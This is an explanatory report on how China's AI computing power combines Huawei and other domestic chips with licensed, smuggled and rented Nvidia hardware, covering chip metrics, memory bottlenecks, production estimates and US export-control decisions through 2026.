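# How imported and rented Nvidia chips supplement China's own AI chip production

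## The four sources of Chinese AI computing power and how they are measured

AI companies train and run their models on AI chips, processors that do very large numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia, a US company, designs the most widely used ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. In October 2022 the US government began restricting sales of the best AI chips to China. The United States and its allies also keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of Chinese factories, so the AI chips China makes are weaker than Nvidia's and fewer than Chinese companies want.

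Those companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, fill much of the gap with foreign chips. They buy some legally, get others through smugglers, and rent more in data centres outside China. Chinese-designed chips are the fourth source of computing power. How much each source matters for frontier work (training, improving and serving the most capable AI models) depends partly on how computing power is measured, because the usual unit overstates the usefulness of some chips and understates that of others.

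### Who owns the chips and who can cut them off

Huawei's Ascend series is the largest family of Chinese-designed AI chips. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller firms design others. Chinese companies own these chips and run them in data centres in China, for their own models or for customers. No foreign government can take back chips already installed in China, but the US government can restrict access to the machines, memory and foreign manufacturing needed to make new ones.

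Those foreign inputs have mattered a good deal. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, revealed processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) from TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire counts nearly three million Ascend dies that TSMC illicitly made in 2023 and 2024. Chinese-designed chips are therefore not always made with DUV, the older technology for printing circuits that is open to China.

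A licensed import is a foreign chip that reaches China legally, either because it falls below the US control threshold or because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, has licensed the sale. The Chinese buyer owns the chip and uses it in China. Washington can block a sale by refusing the licence, and Beijing can block it by keeping its companies from buying, as it did with Nvidia's H20. Neither measure has much effect once the chip has arrived.

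Smuggled chips are also located in China and owned by Chinese buyers, but they arrived without the required licence. US law already forbids this trade, so the remaining task is to find the sellers, the middlemen and the countries the chips pass through. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the export controls depend on detecting diversion through third countries and checking who uses a chip after its sale, but provide no means of doing either. Smuggled chips are also less reliable for the buyer. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt by the newsletter ChinaTalk to count every chip, points out that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them.

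Rented overseas compute usually belongs to a cloud company outside China. The chips are in a country such as Malaysia, and engineers in China send them work over a network. This is the only source that a foreign government can shut down while the chips are running, because the data centre and its owner are subject to the host country's law and often to American law too. For years, US controls did not block this access, and McGuire wrote in December 2025 that they let Chinese companies rent chips they were not allowed to own. In November 2026, BIS began to require a licence for chips that go into data centres serving Chinese-headquartered customers above a set amount of computing power. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to prevent remote computing from being used to get around the controls on shipments.

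### What goes into an AI chip

A chip factory builds circuits layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and further steps etch that pattern into the material. Light with a shorter wavelength produces finer lines, which let a designer fit more transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, on each square millimetre. The most advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres.

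A factory with only DUV tools can still print small features by splitting one layer into several patterns and exposing them in turn, a technique called multipatterning. Each extra exposure takes machine time and must align almost perfectly with the last, so output falls and costs rise. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses this technique. By Epoch AI's figures, its densest process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin.

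China lacks EUV tools because the only company that sells them, ASML, is Dutch, and the Netherlands has not licensed their export to China. US controls on chipmaking equipment also cover them. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-built substitutes until after 2030.

A designer can compensate for low transistor density with a bigger die, up to a point. Defects are spread roughly evenly across a wafer, so the chance that a die has none falls exponentially with its area. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two of about 400 in its successor, the Ascend 950, for which Huawei depends much more on SMIC. The Ascend 950 performs fewer operations per second than the 910C.

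The processor die also needs a constant supply of data, which ordinary memory on a circuit board delivers too slowly. Chipmakers therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor, on a base with thousands of fine wires. Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same processor die, as IFP, a US think tank, explains. The H200 is better at running models because it has six HBM stacks of a more advanced type, while the H100 has five. The United States placed export controls on HBM in December 2024. Chinese firms produce little HBM so far, and Epoch AI considers it the main limit on Huawei's production.

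Software also affects how much of a chip's theoretical speed a real job gets. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a mature software platform, and Huawei's through CANN, which is much less mature. On paper, Huawei's 910C has about 80 percent of the H100's processing power, but McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found it performs about 60 percent as well. Weaker software is probably part of the reason for the gap.

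### Training and inference

Training creates a model by processing an enormous body of data and repeatedly adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Thousands of chips have to work together for weeks or months to do the arithmetic. McGuire writes that training requires both high processing power and high memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor.

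Inference is the use of a trained model to answer requests, and it has two stages. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. It uses each parameter it fetches from memory for many words of the prompt, so its speed is limited by how fast it can calculate. During decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token it has to read the model's parameters again, along with a stored record of the conversation so far, so its arithmetic units spend much of that time waiting for memory.

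Epoch AI describes two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 that share the same compute die. The 950PR has slower memory and is meant for prefill. The 950DT uses HBM, which is scarce, and is meant for work that needs the extra bandwidth.

### Total processing performance and the H100-equivalent

US export rules rate chips by total processing performance, or TPP. BIS (2023) set out the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

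MacTOPS is how many trillion multiplications, each followed by an addition, the chip can perform per second at its peak. The formula doubles this number because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits scores 600 × 8 = 4,800, and so does a chip that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts. The score excludes the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data.

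The rule controls any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and it sets lower thresholds for chips with high performance relative to their area. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with those limits in mind. A table in LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) lists the H20 at 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. Multiplying the two figures gives a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which one of the rule's lower bands begins.

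To add up different chips, researchers usually convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public data set, divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists as 1,979 trillion. Others divide the chip's TPP by the H100's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty text, calculates the H100's TPP as 15,824 from its 16-bit speed. The 8-bit speed gives 15,832 because of rounding.

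Here is how the main chips convert:

- The H20 comes to 296 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.15 H100e.
- The H200 has the H100's processor and so a TPP of 15,832, or 1 H100e.
- The Ascend 910C has a TPP of 12,800, a Bernstein Research figure that Cao, in *Why Nvidia’s H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions of China’s Huawei*, passes on. That makes 0.81 H100e. ChinaTalk's totals imply a little less, about 0.77.
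- The Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 8,000 and 0.51 H100e.
- The B300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, gets its highest score at 4 bits. Epoch AI's figure of 13,500 trillion operations per second gives a TPP of 54,000. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, put it at 23.6 times the H20, which works out at about 56,000. Either way it comes to roughly 3.5 H100e.

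The two definitions give different values for the B300 because its 4-bit arithmetic raises its TPP but doesn't affect a count based on 8-bit operations. By the 8-bit count, an earlier Blackwell chip, the B200, is worth only about 2.5 H100e. Blackwell chips reach Chinese users mainly through smuggling and overseas rental, so a TPP-based tally makes those two sources look larger than an 8-bit count does.

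Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule applies above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. By the same arithmetic, that threshold is about 760 H100s or 220 B300s.

### Why memory bandwidth changes the ranking

Neither TPP nor H100e contains any term for memory. The table ranks the same chips both ways.

| Chip | TPP | H100e | Rank by H100e | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | Rank by bandwidth |
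|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000–56,000 | about 3.5 | 1 | 8.0 | 1 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 1.0 | 2 (tie) | 4.8 | 2 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 1.0 | 2 (tie) | 3.35 | 5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,800 | 0.81 | 4 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 0.51 | 5 (tie) | 4.0 | 3 (tie) |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 0.51 | 5 (tie) | 1.6 | 7 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 7 | 4.0 | 3 (tie) |

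The H20 goes from last place to a tie for third. In a simplified example, a model has 40 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, so it fills 40 gigabytes. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 80 billion operations. To prefill a prompt of 10,000 tokens at peak speed, an H100 needs about 0.4 seconds and an H20 about 2.7. In decode, the chip has to read all 40 gigabytes for each new token. The H20 can do that 100 times a second and the H100 only 84 times, so for a single user the H20 writes the answer about a fifth faster. When the chip was new, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reached a similar figure in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, putting the H20 at over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models.

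This advantage is limited because a server normally handles many users together, reading the parameters once to produce a token for each of them. Each additional user requires more arithmetic but no extra reading of the parameters. In the example above, ignoring the bandwidth that stored conversations take up, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at nearly 300. The H20 is still useful for inference. LMSYS reports that Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, has served DeepSeek's R1 model on very large clusters of H20s.

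The H20's low computing speed is hard to work around in training. Matching the peak computing speed of 1,000 H100s takes about 6,700 H20s, which all need power, space and network connections and must stay synchronized.

The choice of unit can therefore change how large a source appears. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million H20s and converts them to roughly 224,000 H100e. Measured by memory bandwidth, the same chips equal about 1.8 million H100s. ChinaTalk acknowledges that H100e understates the H20's capability but uses the unit because it lacks a better one. This seems fair as long as readers don't treat the total as a measure of how many users China can serve.

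US regulators ran into the same problem. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the control thresholds took no account of memory size or bandwidth. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that opened the way for H200 sales, limits case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 is within these limits, but the B300 exceeds both.

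### The domestic share, and stocks versus flows

The domestic share is the part of Chinese companies' usable computing power that comes from Chinese-designed chips. Write D for those chips, L for licensed imports, S for smuggled chips and R for rented overseas compute, all in H100e:

Domestic share = D ÷ (D + L + S + R)

If every source supplied 100 units, the domestic share would be 25 percent. Leaving out smuggled chips (S) and rented computing power (R) would raise it to 50 percent. Some published data do leave them out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership, so it credits rented computing power to the cloud company that owns the chips, and it excludes smuggled chips from its Chinese figures. A domestic share calculated from those figures will therefore be too high. D also counts a 910C in full even when it contains TSMC dies, so a high domestic share can coexist with heavy reliance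 on foreign factories.

Figures also differ in whether they measure a stock, meaning all the computing power available on a given date, or a flow, meaning the amount added in a year. ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate of about 904,000 H100e of Chinese-designed chips is a stock that built up over several years. Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100e for Huawei covers production in 2026 alone. The two numbers are close, but treating them as the same kind of measure would badly distort any comparison.

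The domestic share of the stock can differ a lot from the domestic share of the yearly flow. Suppose Chinese companies have 100 units of computing power from Chinese-designed chips and 300 from everything else, and in the next year add 150 and 50. The domestic share of that year's flow is 75 percent, but the domestic share of the stock rises only from 25 to about 42 percent. Rented compute complicates the calculation further because it leaves the stock when the contract ends or a government forbids the service, while a chip that a Chinese company owns stays in the stock until it fails or the company retires it.

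## What Chinese factories supply

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the computing power in the AI chips that Chinese companies design and produce each year, so its output is a good guide to how much China can add without buying or renting foreign chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei's 2026 output is 1.5 million Ascend chips, up from 800,000 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship the same number. Those 1.5 million chips would have about as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s.

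Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in the same year, with a combined computing power of 23 million H100e. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing power on average, so its total is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, it is 6 percent. If 4 percent of Nvidia's output reached Chinese users by any route, it would match everything Huawei makes. Nvidia sells worldwide, so these figures don't compare China with the United States.

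### How the estimate adds up

Each type of Ascend uses a different kind of memory, and Epoch AI works out how many chips each supply of memory could equip. The H100e column in the table shows the number of chips multiplied by about 0.51 for an Ascend 950 and 0.79 for a 910C.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 | 43% |
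| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 | 39% |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 | 14% |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 5% |

The 950PR doesn't use HBM. Epoch AI thinks it uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones and laptops, probably from CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer. CXMT was already making plenty of LPDDR in early 2026. The figure of 750,000 comes from a press report on Huawei's shipping plans.

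The 910C uses HBM that Chinese firms bought before US controls took full effect at the end of December 2024. BIS had announced the controls four weeks earlier. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, count 13 million stacks in total, including 7 million that Samsung shipped during those four weeks. Epoch AI calculates what was left for 2026 as follows:

- It assumes that 80 percent of the stacks went to Huawei. At 16 gigabytes each, they held about 166 million gigabytes.
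- In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 of the older 910B chips, with 64 gigabytes each, and 610,000 910Cs, with 128 gigabytes each. One chip in five fails when the dies and memory are put together, so this production used up about 122 million gigabytes.
- The remaining 45 million gigabytes are enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs, after the same losses.

Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips because it believes HBM smuggled in during 2025 was used in that year's production, leaving part of the stockpile unused. It expects the stockpile to run out by the end of 2026.

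The 950DT needs a newer type of HBM than the stockpile contains. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC, can supply enough for 240,000 chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each. It estimates that smuggled HBM adds enough for another 80,000, but calls this figure highly speculative. Epoch AI looked for unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors allegedly involved in smuggling, then converted the excess revenue into memory at an assumed $15 per gigabyte.

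The estimate for Chinese HBM also depends on timing. CXMT was expanding production during 2026, and Epoch AI allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Its timing assumptions reduce the year's output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Reports from late in the year suggest this caution was justified. According to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume by 25 November, and Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source.

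The 950DT is the least certain part of the estimate. If Huawei shipped none in 2026, its output would fall to about 720,000 H100e, or 3 percent of Nvidia's, but the overall comparison with Nvidia would change little.

### Why memory runs short before processor dies do

An Ascend needs processor dies, which SMIC can make with DUV tools, and memory. Whichever is scarcer sets the number of finished chips.

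The dies for the Ascend 950 take up little of SMIC's capacity. Each chip has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, so the 1.07 million chips in the table need 2.14 million dies. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 140. If only 30 percent of the dies worked, SMIC would use about 51,000 wafers in the year, or about 4,200 a month.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's capacity at its most advanced level would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called the 2025 figure conservative. On those numbers, the Ascend 950 would use about 7 percent of SMIC's advanced capacity, or 14 percent if the share of working dies were half as high. SMIC also makes phone processors and other companies' AI chips, but it has room to make many more Ascend dies. Patel and colleagues estimated that Ascend production would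 need at most 20,000 wafers a month.

SMIC built this capacity despite the export controls. Patel and colleagues point out that ASML could still sell China some DUV machines capable of this work. Japan and the Netherlands tended to adopt new US controls months later or not at all, which gave Chinese firms time to stock up on equipment. Huawei is also building its own chip factories.

HBM is much harder for China to make. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* describes three parts: the memory dies, a base die that routes signals in and out of the stack, and the packaging that holds the stack together. CXMT has trouble with the memory dies and the stacking. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that about 35 percent of its HBM dies work and that about 70 percent of the stacks survive assembly, where dies can crack, warp or bond badly. Multiplying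 the two gives the overall yield, or usable share of production, which is about 25 percent.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to make ordinary memory instead of HBM. A worldwide shortage has pushed up the price of ordinary memory, and a wafer of it yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025, only about 5,000 of the 265,000 wafers CXMT processed each month were for HBM. They expect about 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028, partly because they think the Chinese government will push for HBM production. CXMT's stock market prospectus doesn't mention HBM.

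In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. They calculated that without the HBM shortage, Chinese factories could make the dies for more than 5 million 910Cs.

The same article predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's estimate is 50% higher than that, mainly because Huawei designed the 950PR to work without HBM. Patel and colleagues had rejected slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei accepted the lower bandwidth and reserved the 950PR for prefill. The article's forecast for Chinese HBM has been more accurate. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips is close to the predicted range, although the 950DT needs less memory than a 910C.

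China made some progress in producing HBM during 2026. In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that technical barriers were delaying CXMT's mass production. By August, CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's H200, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In October, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cited a Reuters report that limited production would begin within two months, with 20 to 30 percent of the output usable. The figure for SK Hynix, the market leader, is about 70 percent. In tests, CXMT's product performed more like the previous generation, HBM3.

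The shortage has already affected buyers. Popa notes that in September, Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent as memory became more expensive. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei also admitted that month that it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

### Foreign parts in Chinese-designed chips

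The nearly three million dies that TSMC made for Huawei could have supplied almost every Ascend chip of 2024 and 2025, so Huawei's past output is weaker evidence of what Chinese factories can produce than it seems. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. A 910B contains one die and a 910C two, so these chips needed between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies, or up to 2.8 million allowing for packaging losses.

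SMIC was making Ascend dies in the same period, so some of the chips were at least partly Chinese-made, but the shipment figures can't show how many. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around US export controls by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out by the middle of 2026.

Huawei depended even more on foreign suppliers for memory. Until the end of 2025, nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in its Ascend chips came from abroad, mostly from Samsung. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the 910Cs and the 950DTs with smuggled memory make up 43 percent of Huawei's computing power, while chips with Chinese HBM make up only 14 percent.

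SMIC makes most of the processor dies in the Ascend 950, so foreign dies should matter less from now on. Foreign memory will probably keep arriving. Wang and colleagues describe one route, in which companies in third countries ship partly assembled modules that don't count as finished AI chips. Chinese firms then remove the HBM from these modules and put it beside their own processors.

Some of the equipment used with the chips may be foreign too. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC made Huawei's server processors and the network switches for its large systems, after shell companies ordered them. If so, SMIC has had more capacity for AI chips.

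### Why the limit shifts to the chips themselves by 2028

Once the stockpile of foreign HBM is gone, Huawei's output of chips with HBM will depend on how much HBM Chinese firms can make and smugglers can bring in. Epoch AI projects that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028, around 1 percent of Nvidia's production that year. The 121,000 H100e in the table for 2026 are half a percent of Nvidia's production that year. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Nvidia produces more than 20 times as much throughout the period.

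Epoch AI divides the difference between the two companies into how much usable HBM each has and how much computing power each builds for every gigabyte of it:

Nvidia's lead in computing power = its lead in usable HBM × its lead in computing power per gigabyte

- In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Multiplied together, these make a lead of nearly 200 times.
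- In 2028, the two leads are 11 times and 9 times, for a total of about 100 times.

Memory accounts for most of the difference in 2026. By 2028, CXMT should devote many more wafers to HBM and waste fewer of them, so Nvidia's lead in memory shrinks. Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte grows because its chips improve faster. Epoch AI also expects TSMC's twofold lead over SMIC in transistor density to last until 2030.

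Huawei can't easily make up for the memory shortage by putting more processing power beside each gigabyte. At roughly the same transistor density, each chip would need more or larger dies, and Epoch AI warns that SMIC's wafer output could then become the limit. SMIC has spare capacity today partly because so little memory is available for its dies.

The figures for 2028 depend on guesses about Rubin Ultra, a future Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes of memory per chip, but reports range from 192 gigabytes to one terabyte. If Nvidia uses more memory per chip, its computing power per gigabyte will be lower and Huawei will look less far behind. Huawei also compares better on memory bandwidth, where its output from Chinese HBM rises from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028.

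More smuggling would raise Huawei's output but leave it far below Nvidia's. If Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, its output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. The memory would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. In an optimistic Epoch AI scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

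### Huawei's plans for new chips

Huawei has since brought forward the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960. In April 2026, a slide from Huawei (2026) scheduled it for the last quarter of 2027. In September, the company announced that one version, the 960DT, would launch in the first quarter of 2027 and another, the 960PR, in the third. 腾讯科技's *华为“韬定律”新进展* reports that both should double the performance of their predecessors, and that the 970 and 980 will follow in 2028 and 2029.

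Launching new chips earlier makes better use of the scarce memory if each chip does more with every gigabyte, but it doesn't increase the memory supply. Most of the improvement in the chips has to come from larger dies, which are more often ruined by defects, or from more dies in each chip, which makes assembly more likely to fail. Finer circuits will contribute little. According to Epoch AI, the 960 uses the same SMIC process as the 950, and the process likely to be used for the 970 fits only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area.

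In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack processor dies on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, and Epoch AI doesn't expect a stacked Ascend before 2030. The reason for the wait is that larger dies are more likely to contain defects. If 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, the same density of defects leaves only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. Two randomly chosen phone dies would then both work about half the time, compared with less than 2 percent of the time for two of the large dies. Nvidia plans to stack its own, denser dies from 2028.

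### Other Chinese designers

Huawei has several Chinese competitors. Figures from the market research firm IDC, which 腾讯科技 passes on, put shipments by all Chinese suppliers in 2025 at about 1.65 million AI cards:

- Huawei shipped about 812,000.
- T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, shipped about 265,000.
- Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip unit, shipped about 116,000.
- Cambricon, an independent designer that counts ByteDance among its customers, also shipped about 116,000.

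That leaves about 340,000 for everyone else. Hygon, Biren and Moore Threads are among the smaller firms developing their own software and large systems.

By this count, Huawei shipped about half of the cards, while Epoch AI attributes 80 percent of the computing power to it. Both figures can be right if its competitors' cards are much less powerful on average. If Huawei's share of computing power is also 80 percent in 2026, all Chinese designers together will produce about 1.1 million H100e this year, less than 5 percent of Nvidia's output.

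The other designers need the same Chinese HBM as Huawei, so their output doesn't simply add to Huawei's. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as rivals expand. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that both companies were set to gain a larger share of China's AI server market. But by October, Cambricon's sales had fallen short of expectations because chips were in short supply.

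### The Horinger data centre

Huawei connects its chips into large systems to make up for each chip's weakness. A CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs over a fast network. By September 2026, Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 systems built from 910Cs, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each had 384 chips, they would contain at least 384,000 in total, or about 300,000 H100e.

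Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is one of the places where Huawei has concentrated its chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the site has 81,000 H100e of computing power from 910B and 910C chips. That equals about 9 percent of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, although the chips were made over a longer period. Epoch AI puts the site's cost at $6.4 billion and the power supply for its computers at 170 megawatts.

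Epoch AI tracks the construction in satellite images. It treats a building as operational when the structure is complete and the fans on its cooling towers are turning, which shows up as coloured smears in the images. The first building was running by June 2025, with 19,000 H100e. A second had brought the total to 41,000 by May 2026, and a third had doubled that by August.

Epoch AI expects another building to raise the total to 104,000 H100e in late December 2026. The next building, due in early 2028, reportedly has room for 100,000 Ascend chips. Epoch AI assumes that these will be 950DTs and that Huawei will fill about 76 percent of the space, as is typical in the area. Because each 950DT has only about half the computing power of an H100, those 76,000 chips would add less than 40,000 H100e and bring the site to about 141,000.

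## US decisions on selling the H20 and H200

Chinese companies can buy directly from Nvidia to make up for the shortage of Ascend chips. Since 2022, the US government has several times changed both the export control threshold and its willingness to license chips above it, and Nvidia has twice redesigned its chips to stay under the threshold.

### Chips designed to fit the thresholds

The first rule, issued in October 2022, covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and links that exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then its most widely used AI chip, had a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600. Nvidia slowed the links to 400, left the processor unchanged and sold this version to China as the A800. It did the same with the H100, whose links run at 900, to make the H800. Slower links are a handicap mainly in training, where thousands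 of chips constantly exchange results, so the A800 and H800 performed about as well as the originals for most other work.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the condition about links, so a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to subject a chip to export controls. That ended unlicensed sales of the A800 and H800. BIS also added the lower bands, one starting at a TPP of 2,400 and another at 1,600 for chips with a performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) of at least 3.2.

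The H20 avoids both. Nvidia kept the H100's large die of 814 square millimetres and disabled most of the computing power, so the density is only 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. Its high memory bandwidth was allowed because the rule set no limit on memory.

### The H20 restriction and its reversal

In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped these sales without changing the thresholds. It sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. BIS can use such a letter to impose a requirement on a single company immediately, without publishing a rule. Nvidia told investors that officials worried the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company took a charge of about $4.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

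According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the restriction lasted about three months. In July, Nvidia applied to resume sales and said that US officials had assured it of prompt approval. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected. Wccftech quotes him as saying that the H20 had played a significant role in the rise of DeepSeek and similar companies.

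In August, Nvidia and its US competitor AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these chips in China in return for the licences. The legal basis was doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act, which gives BIS most of its powers, forbids charging a fee for a licence application. Two weeks later, Nvidia said the government had not published a regulation setting out the payment. The arrangement soon mattered much less because Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20.

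### The H200 decision

According to a law firm's note on JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X for a 25 percent fee. The announcement followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

This was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales. The H200's TPP is 6.7 times the H20's and 3.3 times the control threshold. The H200 was the same chip that US customers bought, not one designed to fit under export limits. It had come out in 2023 and was a generation behind Blackwell, which the administration still refused to license.

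Trump's reasons were mostly economic. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him on American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in its announcement that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

Many in Congress disagreed, including Republicans. On 21 January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, a bill by its Republican chairman, Brian Mast. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports that the act would let Congress block exports of AI chips to adversaries and would ban Blackwell sales to China for two years.

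### What the January 2026 rule requires

BIS put the H200 decision into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, it had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China with a presumption of denial. The rule introduced case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second, though BIS and the other departments involved can still refuse any application. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

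The limits are just high enough for the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. They exceed the H200's specifications, but Nvidia can't design a stronger chip for China to fit them, as it designed the H20 to fit earlier limits, because the rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it.

The easier policy also applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from anywhere else, and for chips sold to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries. Alibaba can therefore apply for H200s to put in a data centre in Beijing, but has little chance of a licence to own the same chips in Malaysia. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, Nvidia has to bring it to the United States before sending it to China.

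A sale goes through these steps:

1. The Chinese buyer tells Nvidia who will use the chips, how it screens its own customers and how it guards the building.
2. Nvidia applies to BIS, certifying that the sale meets the rule's conditions and attaching the evidence.
3. BIS and the reviewing departments approve or refuse the application.
4. Nvidia imports the chips into the United States and pays a 25 percent tariff on them.
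5. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment on US soil. It checks the chip's TPP, memory size, memory bandwidth and link speed against the application. Nvidia sends the results to BIS.
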